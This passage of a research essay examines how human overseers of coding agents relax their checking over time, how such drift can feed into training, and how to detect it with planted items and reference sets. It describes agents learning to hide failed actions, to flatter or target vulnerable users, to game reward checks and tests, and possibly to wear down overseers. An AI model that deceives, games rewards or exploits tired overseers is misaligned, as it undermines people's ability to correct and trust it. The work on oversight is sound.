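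These standing permissions make the 97% approval rate harder to interpret. When users exempt routine commands from approval, the remaining prompts should be less routine on average, and users should refuse a larger share of them. Instead, the approval rate rose from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Users might have been reading less closely, but very broad rules also exempt dangerous commands, and the two figures may not cover the same kinds of prompt.

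### What developers say about their own checking

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers put in most of their effort before and after a run. They set limits on the agent, drafted plans with it and reviewed the finished code, but rarely watched it work. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

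How closely these developers checked the agent's work depended a good deal on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know what it did. Another was willing to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. This looks more like justified relaxation than drift, although the interviews covered a single point in time and can't show whether either developer had once been stricter. Some shortcuts were riskier, including the reliance on plans and test results discussed earlier under automation complacency.

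*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports much more worrying results from a survey of 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Developers reported how carefully they reviewed the agent's code and how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The share was lowest for letting the agent read passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%.

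Reviewing code is a poor substitute for checking what an agent did, since a command can send a password to an outside server without leaving a trace in the code. Only 20% of the developers kept or audited a log of their agents' actions.

Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

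These are people's own estimates of their habits, and approving without close review can be sensible for a familiar command. Some respondents may also tend to give high answers to every question, which would make awareness and careless approval appear related. The sample is not representative, and the researchers discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because people had finished suspiciously fast. The researchers surveyed people only once. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that scrutiny falls as prompts accumulate within a session, but they leave testing this to future work.

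### Alertness after a visible failure

A laboratory study offers some evidence of how quickly an overseer's alertness can fade. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, failed the automatic checks on another, and passed them despite containing an error on the third. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. To find errors the checks missed, they had to read the code, think about the requirements or run their own tests.

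When a silent error came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants caught and fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they did so in only 1 of 11. A single success may have undone the effect of the failure, but the 11 cases came from six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference barely held up after adjustment for difficulty. Across the whole study, participants who had already encountered a visible failure caught silent errors about as often as those who had not.

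Participants caught 28% of silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second, which came after they had seen how their first three solutions performed. The researchers varied which tasks came in which round, so easier tasks can't explain the improvement, but practice could explain some of it. Anthropic found the opposite trend in its testers, who got no comparable feedback. Telling people about errors they missed may therefore counteract a decline, as feedback did in Mackworth's experiments.

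Participants had little sense of when they had missed a silent error. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. Participants who caught one silent error and missed another usually reported checking more thoroughly for the one they caught.

Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to success rates, but skill in Python did. The rates were 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. An overseer who supervises agents for years but stops programming might therefore get worse at the job, because their Python skill could fade without their added experience making up for it.

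Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. One described checking the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they chose to check less when a task mattered little or time was short, and some noticed only after something went wrong that they had stopped checking.

### Four explanations of rising approval

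The evidence suggests that fatigue, justified trust, better agents and a change in who uses them have all raised approval rates to some degree.

Fatigue has the most direct support, because testers who had already answered 50 prompts refused less often. Trust based on evidence can't easily explain that difference. By the 3/n rule, 50 harmless prompts are still compatible with a danger rate of about 6%, so they gave testers little reason to stop looking. Standing permissions are also consistent with fatigue, since people tired of prompts have an obvious motive to get rid of them. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that it had adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. But fatigue within a session does not by itself explain why approval rose over months. Users would also have to receive more prompts than before or recover too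 little between sessions, and neither appears in the published data.

If trust is justified, people should check less where mistakes are unlikely or do little harm. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did this. Anthropic's staff also had reason to step in less, since Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while their interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3. The survey by Wu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with justified trust. They asked developers how much independence they gave an agent in each of 11 activities, from documentation to security. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities only 2%. Some of the remaining variation may come from developers who distinguish sensibly between activities in their own ways, but on average the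 answers depended far more on the developer than on the activity.

People may also misjudge an agent's record because they forget its failures. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had let them down, only half described a specific failure of the relevant sort. Participants recognized many more when shown written examples. Of the 16 people who judged a scenario about excessive flattery, 13 had experienced such flattery, but no participant had mentioned it unprompted. An overseer's memory of a year with few failures is therefore weak evidence that few occurred.

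Agents have improved, which probably accounts for some of the drop in refusals from 7% to 3%. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Success rates rose, and the share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. In the Reddit posts, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of all reported failures over 18 months, though that share could also have fallen because people complained more about other things. None of these figures measures how often an agent proposes a dangerous command. Deploying and configuring software, where a mistake can do more damage, grew from 14% to 21% of Claude Code sessions. Better agents can't explain the testers' result, because the vendor had supplied the dangerous command.

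The mix of users was also changing. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and the fastest growth outside software was in management, sales and law. Many of these people may not know what a shell command does, and may approve it for that reason. People who often refused may have stopped using the agent, which would also raise the approval rate. But those most annoyed by prompts could switch them off, leaving more careful users to answer the rest, which would lower it. The net effect could be to raise or lower the 97% figure. Selection is a stronger rival explanation for the rise in automatic approval from new to experienced accounts.

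A study that followed the same users from their first session would settle much of this, particularly if it included a planted dangerous command every few weeks. Anthropic can already link a user's Claude Code sessions, so it could at least check whether individual users approve more over time or whether cautious users leave.

### Signs of standard drift

Approval rates alone can't distinguish drift in overseers' standards from inattention, and none of the studies above asked the same overseers to judge the same actions again months later.

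The closest evidence of this drift comes from a study by Mittal and colleagues. Each of the 73 users read five scenarios in which an agent failed, for example by switching off a safety control or acting without permission. They rated each failure's seriousness on a five-point scale and said whether it had happened to them. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious than people who found it plausible but hadn't experienced it. Their willingness to delegate again was also about 0.9 points higher.

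Living through failures may have made these users more tolerant, as desensitization would predict. Recovering from a failure may also have taught them that it was recoverable and what to do next time. Mittal and colleagues connect the lower ratings to such practical remedies. Users with first-hand experience were more likely to suggest clearer instructions or more checking by hand. One person who rated a failure as only slightly serious had since become more vigilant, and made a habit of reviewing every change instead of trusting the agent's summary.

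Selection could produce the same pattern. All the participants were frequent users, so the sample excluded anyone who had stopped using agents after a bad failure. The failures participants remembered may also have been milder than those in the scenarios. Researchers would need ratings from before and after a failure to separate these possibilities.

The higher rate of careless approval among developers who know of incidents could have a similar explanation. These developers may have come to see incidents as a normal part of working with agents. It is equally possible that they were already relaxed and learned about the incidents through their own mishaps. A survey taken at one point in time can't show which came first.

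Standing permissions are perhaps the most concrete sign that a user's standards are changing, because the user has written down what the agent may do without asking. As these rules become more common, users formally accept more actions that they once had to approve individually. But a rule that allows every Python program is weak evidence of what the user considers safe, because many users may have written one just to stop the interruptions.

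## How drifting approvals can affect the training of agents

A mistaken approval usually affects one task. If a developer also uses approvals to train the agent, an overseer's drift could influence how later versions behave for everyone. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers use people's approvals and ratings to train agents or to choose between versions.
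2. A worn-down overseer's approval is weaker evidence that the work is good.
3. Training then favours whatever wins approval, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.
4. Such output lowers scrutiny further.

Companies have documented the first premise for a few products, and experiments give the second some support. Evidence from chatbots supports the third, but it is still conjecture for agents' plans. The fourth is conjecture as an account of change over time, and no published study appears to have observed the whole loop. The loop would require only a difference between what people approve and what is good, not bad intent from developers.

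### Where users' reactions enter training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, each answer receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a maker of coding tools, records real users' responses to the current version of its Composer model, turns them into rewards and adjusts the model. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it, as often as every five hours.

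In one comparison, users kept the new version's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Users who read less closely would also keep more edits and complain less. Gradual drift among all users can't explain the difference, because such a comparison runs both versions over the same period. But the new version's output might have led users to check less.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training on 125,528 records of senior engineers working with a coding assistant. An AI judge labelled each of the engineers' replies. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive, because satisfied people tend to move on to the next request without comment.

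An engineer who overlooks a fault also moves on without objecting. The team's most successful method pushes the model away from work that drew a negative reply and trains it to imitate work that drew a neutral one. If a tired engineer misses a fault, the model could therefore be trained to copy it instead of avoiding it. The AI judge also records whether the engineer's verdict was fair, which might correct some of these errors. However, the records it reviews omit the lengthy output of the agent's tools, which may contain evidence of a fault.

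Neither company describes rewarding an agent directly for an approved permission prompt. An approval could still affect training indirectly, by letting the session continue without a complaint.

### What a tired overseer's approval is worth

The paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which suggests how an approval can lose value. Suppose half of an agent's plans are sound and half are fluent but faulty. The approval rates below are invented.

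| Overseer | Sound plans approved | Faulty plans approved | Gap | Share of approved plans that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95% | 10% | 85 points | 90% |
| Tired | 97% | 60% | 37 points | 62% |

The tired overseer approves slightly more of the sound plans, but the gap that favours them in training has shrunk by more than half. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such a change does in a common form of reinforcement learning, which compares several answers to the same request. If p is the share of bad answers, it changes at the rate

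dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where J is the gap, η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. While J is positive, bad answers eventually die out, and a smaller gap only delays this. If J is negative, bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point when they trained a small model on programming tasks and deliberately corrupted its rewards.

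In the example, the tired overseer's verdicts also vary less, which lowers σ and partly offsets the smaller gap. When half the plans are faulty, the agent learns at a little over half the speed it would with the alert overseer. This is an important limit on the feedback argument, because approvals that are less informative about quality can still move training in the right direction.

When an agent has no sound plan to offer, overseer fatigue can reverse which behaviour training favours. Suppose the agent must either admit that it is stuck or propose a fluent but faulty plan. Overseers approve 30% of admissions whether they are tired or not, but they approve 10% of faulty plans when alert and 60% when tired. Training on the alert overseers' approvals would favour the admission, while training on the tired overseers' approvals would favour the faulty plan. Even if half the training data came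 from alert overseers, the faulty plan would be approved more often, by 35% to 30%.

### Raters whose criteria change

Overseers' approvals can also change because their idea of good work has changed. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals grade a language model's output, mostly on a task of picking out names from tweets. Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model fell short, they wanted to pass answers made up mostly of proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues called such changes criteria drift.

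A shift like this is harder to remove than random error, because collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't average it out. The graders had also fitted their rule to the model's behaviour, so the model influenced the standard they used to judge it.

Criteria drift can also make people stricter. Some participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of faults, and one said that grading had revealed rules missing from the original instructions. Another twice gave a bad grade to an answer they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. So a rater whose criteria never change may be repeating an early mistake.

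The later paper *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also suggests that raters may be reasonably updating their beliefs, and asks how much they are only reacting to the particular outputs they see. Language models that wrote criteria after seeing outputs had the same tendency, so replacing the human rater with a model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The changes Shankar and colleagues saw happened within one sitting, so they are weak evidence about drift over months.

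### What training on approval favours

A ChatGPT update shows how approval can distort both training and selection. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model tried too hard to please users, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse.

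Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Nothing suggests that these users were unusually tired, so ordinary approval may be enough to cause the problem.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failed attempt, and they tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. This closely resembles the choice between an admission and a faulty plan, since an overseer who never opens the log can't see failed attempts either.

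In a simulated therapy chat, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent might similarly learn to recognize tired overseers, for example by their one-word replies, though nobody has tested this. The simulated feedback was deliberately easy to exploit, so the experiments show that a model can learn to target certain users but don't measure how often this happens.

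*When Your AIs Deceive You* adds theoretical support with a proof that when people see only part of what happened, training on their ratings can fail in two ways, one of which is deception.

Evidence from real evaluators is disputed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on a stand-in for human approval made models better at convincing people who had 3 to 10 minutes to check an answer, but no better at the task. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that in the reading task the model was usually given too little of the story to answer correctly, and the system that scored it was given none. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the experiments and didn't test people, but their result removes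 much of the support for the claim that such training generally makes models more convincing without making them more accurate.

Models can also become agreeable without any ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Even models trained only to predict text tended to defer to a claim in the question. The tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objected mostly appeared later, but models trained on example answers already showed it before any training on preferences. To counteract the effect of ratings, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a change to training that prevents agreement with users from rising while altering the resulting model as little as possible.

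For coding agents, the published examples come from flaws in how the developer calculated rewards, not from tired supervisors. Cursor at first discarded cases in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, and Composer learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail the task. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving than simulated tests, so each trick in effect becomes a bug report. This argument holds for failures that users notice, but vigilance drift reduces how many they notice.

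### Whether such output lowers scrutiny

Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy, and trusted sycophantic models more than less sycophantic ones. These studies support the fourth premise for a single encounter. The loop also requires people to scrutinize each new version less than the last because of how developers trained it, and that is untested.

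Findings about agreeable chatbots may also exaggerate the risk for coding agents. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that about 8% of conversations with Claude about relationships and lifestyle could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The rate was substantially lower in software development. Claude Code users still reject many of the agent's plans, so the plans have evidently not become so polished that users stop questioning them.

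### Preferences that the agent can influence

The feedback argument so far assumes only that an agent exploits tired overseers. More troublingly, training could reward an agent for tiring them out. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning to cover this kind of influence by adding a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and the same action can then earn a different reward.

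In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. By his original standards, the first exposure is worth −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he then values each later exposure at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the rewards Bob gives at each moment, its best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him.

An agent rewarded for total approvals over a long job might gain by tiring its overseer with dozens of trivial prompts before a doubtful one. This is conjecture, and it depends on training that credits the early prompts for the later approval. If training scores each request separately, it can reward the agent for exploiting fatigue but not for causing it. However, Carroll and colleagues warn that training over short horizons can create other incentives to influence people. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours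 between pieces of feedback, so each reward may come to cover a longer stretch of behaviour.

Keeping the overseer's original standard can also cause problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when training begins, a system that always uses his initial standard will keep him believing them. A company that trained agents only on its overseers' first-week judgements would similarly preserve their early mistakes and ignore what they had learned since. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of success for people whose preferences change. Each definition either allowed undesirable influence or made the system so cautious that it would often do nothing.

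### Substitutes for users' approval

The main objection to the feedback argument is that developers may hardly use overseers' approvals. According to *The Verification Horizon*, the vast majority of agent training relies on automatic checks, such as tests that the finished code must pass. OpenAI rewards ChatGPT for correctness, helpfulness and safety as well as for answers that users like, but its account doesn't give the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much an approval counts.

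Automatic checks break the loop most completely, because a test gives the same result however tired the overseer is. But tests usually examine only the final code, which may work even if the agent deleted a colleague's branches while producing it. Agents can also cheat on tests, such as by looking up an existing solution. The Qwen Team reports that filtering out badly designed tasks and monitoring the agent's behaviour reduced the rate of tasks solved by cheating from 28.57% to 0.56% across three versions of a benchmark. Overseers' judgement matters most in deciding whether an action was acceptable to the user, which is harder to test automatically.

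When separate paid raters supply the training feedback, the overseer's fatigue doesn't directly affect it. These raters haven't spent the afternoon approving the agent's prompts, and they don't need its work to be finished. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll stress that the known failures in real products came from users' feedback rather than paid raters'. But paid raters can still tire or change their criteria, and expert review is too expensive for large-scale training.

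AI judges don't tire, but they can be worse than a tired person at telling correct work from incorrect work. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but recognized less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Those models' acceptance rates for correct and incorrect feedback therefore differed by at most about 25 points, compared with 37 for the tired overseer in the example. Newer models may well do better.

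Models can also learn to exploit a judge's consistent mistakes during training. The Qwen Team found that models wrote longer and longer code to get higher scores from judges that saw only code and screenshots. This didn't happen with a judge that scored how the finished web page behaved when someone clicked through it. Mitchell and colleagues add that a shift to AI feedback weakens people's ability to correct the system, which is a drawback even if those people were imperfect.

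Some substitutes for human approval still depend partly on it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a model to score coding agents using 24 features of the agents' recorded behaviour and whatever human feedback was available. Drift would affect only the human feedback. But if the model learned a loosened standard from it, the model could keep applying that standard after the overseers had rested or left.

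A developer that trains agents entirely on tests may still choose between finished versions by how users react. It could then pick the version that people question less, even though it used no approvals in training.

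## Detecting drift in overseers

An overseer who objects less often than before may have become worse, or the agent may have become better. Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 actions a year, and the number of objections roughly halves from one year to the next. The table gives two possible reasons.

| | Bad actions | Bad ones caught | Harmless ones objected to | Objections | Bad actions let through |
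|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 90% | 1% | 278 | 20 |
| Next year, if the agent improved | 50 | 90% | 1% | about 145 | 5 |
| Next year, if the overseer drifted | 200 | 45% | 0.5% | 139 | 110 |

Counting only objections can't distinguish the bottom two rows, although 22 times as many bad actions get through in the last row as in the one above it.

A second person could recheck a random sample of approvals. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives 10% as an example sample size. But a good agent's bad actions are so rare that a sample seldom contains one. If an overseer approves 4,000 actions a month and one in 1,000 is bad, a 10% sample will contain no bad actions in about two months out of three. If the overseer began approving twice as many bad actions, the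 sample would still contain none in nearly half of all months.

More sensitive methods use test cases that don't change as the agent improves. A planted test item is a known bad case slipped into the normal flow of work. A reference set is a fixed set of cases that overseers judge again at intervals, so any change in the judgements comes from the overseers. Behavioural traces, such as the time a person spends on each prompt, lack this control but are easy to collect.

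### Threat image projection

Many airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea, which is older than airport screening, to a remark Donald Broadbent made in 1964 about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Threat image projection usually adds an image of a threat to between 1% and 4% of bag scans, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the system added it. If it did, the screener looks at the scan again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag itself. Hofer and Schwaninger report in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*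 that a screener who doesn't respond to an added threat in time gets a message about the miss.

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million such items, which 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. They first asked how many items it takes to rank screeners reliably. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, with the rest due to chance. About 100 items per person gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate was below 90%. If n items give a reliability of r, then k times as many give

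kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

so 400 items would give about 0.9. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the result has consequences for the individual. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 items, more than any screener had seen.

Reliability fell over the four years because hit rates rose and screeners' scores became more alike. This matters less for detecting drift than for ranking screeners, since drift is a change within one person. However, items that nearly everyone catches will only detect severe drift.

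The researchers also checked the scores against nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose hit rate on planted items was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

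Scores on planted items are a reasonable guide to which screeners detect more threats, but a worse guide to what share of threats they detect, because hit rates were higher on planted items than in covert tests. Buser and colleagues think the scores can also show changes over time, but their analysis mostly compares screeners with one another. It gives little evidence on whether a fall in one person's score predicts a fall in that person's detection of real threats.

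### Planting items among an agent's actions

An overseer may catch a planted item only because it looks planted. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 professional screeners on 600 images from an airport's own system. About one image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The researchers estimate that without these misaligned items the miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Easy bags inflated the scores far more, as the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers left out bags with little in them.

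This suggests that employers should worry more about planting commands that are too easy to catch than about small oddities in them. An order to wipe a server during a job about fonts tests little more than whether the person is looking. A better test would use mistakes the agent has actually made, adapted to the current task.

Overseers may also learn to recognize the planted items. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, yet Buser and colleagues could not tell whether hit rates rose because screeners became more skilled or because they recognized the images. This recognition can hide drift, since a person who remembers the planted items can keep catching them while missing more of everything else.

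Planting items also makes bad actions more common, and airports use this to counter the low-prevalence effect. If one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is bad and an employer replaces one in 100 with a planted bad action, the overseer will see bad actions about 11 times as often. By the earlier formula for the best criterion, an overseer with a d′ of 2 who adjusted fully would lower c by about 1.2, a large shift towards objecting. An employer who planted items for only one month a year would therefore measure overseers when they were unusually alert. Blatant items might also make borderline actions look mild by comparison, as in Levari's experiment with increasingly common blue dots, though nobody seems to have tested this with planted items.

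At these rates, 10 of every 11 bad actions are tests, and an overseer may start to treat the tests as the only danger. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it added no test item. They also recommend frequent covert tests, so that screeners keep expecting real threats.

A planted action must also do no harm if the overseer approves it. Anthropic's experiment ensured this by changing only the text on the screen. After such a test in real work, the system should show the agent's actual request and ask again, as the airport system does with the bag, because the overseer has not yet judged that request. Planting faults in finished code is riskier because somebody has to remove them before the code is used, whatever the reviewer decides. A company that trains its agent on overseers' reactions would also have to exclude reactions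 to planted items, or it would penalize the agent for actions it didn't take.

Regulators have been cautious about the method. EDPS lists regularly planting anomalies as a way to keep operators attentive, but only if this doesn't harm their performance or affect other people. ICO's *Human review*, part of the audit guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator, mentions "mystery shopping", which gives reviewers deliberately misleading information, as an option.

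The airport scores also lack usable data on false alarms, because screeners stop many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids. A screener who stopped every bag would score 100% if only hits counted. To calculate d′ and c, an employer must also score overseers on some actions known to be harmless, preferably including a few that look alarming.

### Reference sets and exam marking

Planted items need a right answer, so they are poorly suited to borderline cases, where reasonable people disagree. A reference set can include these cases because it compares the overseer's new verdicts with their own earlier ones. Without borderline cases, the set would miss a modest shift in standards, which changes only the verdicts on cases near the old threshold.

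The overseer should not see the earlier verdicts or know which cases are repeats, since people may stick to an old verdict to stay consistent, as one of Shankar's graders did. Waiting weeks or months and renaming the files makes the cases harder to recognize. It also helps to ask the overseer what each action would do before asking whether it is acceptable. If the overseer describes the action correctly both times but changes the verdict, their standards have changed, or at least how they apply them.

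| What changed | Objections in normal work | Clearly bad planted items caught | Borderline reference cases approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent improved | Fewer | As many | As many |
| The overseer notices less | Fewer | Fewer | About as many, given a separate session with enough time |
| The overseer accepts more | Fewer | About as many | More |

Real results will rarely be this clear, because an overseer who has relaxed for good reason will also catch fewer planted items. An employer therefore still needs separate evidence of how often the agent goes wrong and how much harm it does.

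Exam boards have used related methods to look for drift in their markers. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, examined 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters in the United States gave to responses experts had already scored. The scoring company hid these responses among the students' other answers, at a rate of 5%. The raters' accuracy as a group did not change over time, though individuals varied considerably from day to day. Palermo, who works for a scoring company, measured the size of each score's difference from the expert's but not its direction, so a rater who went from slightly too severe to equally too lenient would appear unchanged.

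Studies of exam markers that measured the direction of drift found small shifts towards leniency. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report on English writing tests in England, found no significant change on the longer task. On the shorter one, experienced markers had become a quarter of a mark more lenient by the fifth check, and new markers half a mark. Both groups had started out too severe, so the drift brought them closer to the correct marks. *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal* (Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou, 2024) followed 104 raters of a Finnish speaking test from 2009 to 2019. Raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience, and those who skipped rating sessions were more likely to be inconsistent.

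These results are mildly reassuring about drift in standards, but exam markers work under unusually favourable conditions. They train on written criteria and examples with agreed scores, and supervisors keep checking their marking. Few people who approve an agent's actions have comparable training or checks.

Comparing overseers only with their colleagues can miss a shift that the whole team shares. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) found that the severity of essay raters drifted towards the mean over five periods. Such raters would agree more with one another even if the mean were wrong. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress says it addresses this problem by having current scorers score responses from an earlier assessment. Guidance from NCES, the federal statistics centre for education, allows their rate of agreement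 with the old scores to differ from the original raters' rate of agreement with one another by up to 8 or 10 percentage points, depending on the type of question. A company could similarly give today's overseers old cases and compare their judgments with those of overseers who have since left.

The choice of old cases can make an overseer appear to have drifted. Suppose an overseer judged 1,000 actions in March, 100 of them bad, and refused 80% of the bad ones and 2% of the rest, or 98 in all. The employer builds a reference set from 50 of the refused actions and 50 of the approved ones. If the overseer judges the set again with the same ability and standard, and chance errors fall on different cases, they will refuse only about 35 of the 100 actions, down from 50. The overseer will seem much more lenient because the employer selected too many of March's chance refusals.

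Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) studied this kind of problem in exams that raters score a second time. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* shows that two common statistics can be misleading, and that reweighting the results corrects their expected values. In the example, weighting refused and approved cases by how common they were in March returns the refusal rate to its original 9.8%.

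Checking people who already cause concern can also produce a false trend. Pinot de Moira, Massey and colleagues (2002), in *Marking consistency over time*, note that senior examiners under pressure concentrate on the weakest markers late in the marking period, which could make marking seem to deteriorate overall. Choosing whom to check at random avoids this. An employer can test whether its method detects drift by asking someone to drift on purpose. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* tested a statistical model of marking this way, using extra raters told to become steadily more severe, become steadily more lenient, or mark differently every day.

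### Behavioural traces

A tool that shows permission prompts can record each answer, how long it took and whether the person opened anything else before answering. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise as the agent's work becomes more complex.

Review time is most useful for showing that an overseer did not read a request. At 250 words a minute, a 200-word plan takes nearly 50 seconds to read, so a person who approves it after three seconds can't have read it all. A long review is much weaker evidence that they did read it, since they may have been doing something else. Average times can also fall because the agent's requests have become simpler, so it is better to compare requests of similar length and risk. It is worrying when an overseer stops spending more time on longer requests, for example when someone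 who used to spend five seconds on short commands and a minute on long scripts now spends four seconds on either.

Reviewers can speed up without becoming less accurate, as the English study of breast X-rays suggests. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a display that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were about as accurate as before. A manager who looked only at review times after introducing such a display might mistake its effect for drift.

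Objection rates are more informative if a company assigns requests to reviewers at random. If several people review the same agent during the same weeks and only one starts objecting less, the reason can't be that the agent improved. That person may have drifted or may have learned to avoid false alarms. Planted items could help to distinguish the two. The comparison fails if the whole team drifts together.

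Overseers ought to request information more often as the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a reviewer who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. But experienced overseers may need to ask less, and asking doesn't guarantee that they learn anything. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the confident misses in the 36-person coding experiment described earlier to generic checks that produced no evidence about the actual fault. These participants would have seemed diligent if judged only by how many checks they made.

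### How many planted items it takes

A single missed planted item is weak evidence that an overseer's judgement has degraded, although Mitchell and colleagues call such misses direct evidence. An overseer who catches 90% of planted items will still miss at least one in a batch of ten about 65% of the time.

Suppose an employer wants to know whether an overseer's hit rate has fallen from 90% to 70%. The employer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance (the power of the test) of detecting the fall if it is real. The test is one-sided because only a fall matters. The number of planted items needed in each period is

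n = [1.645√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

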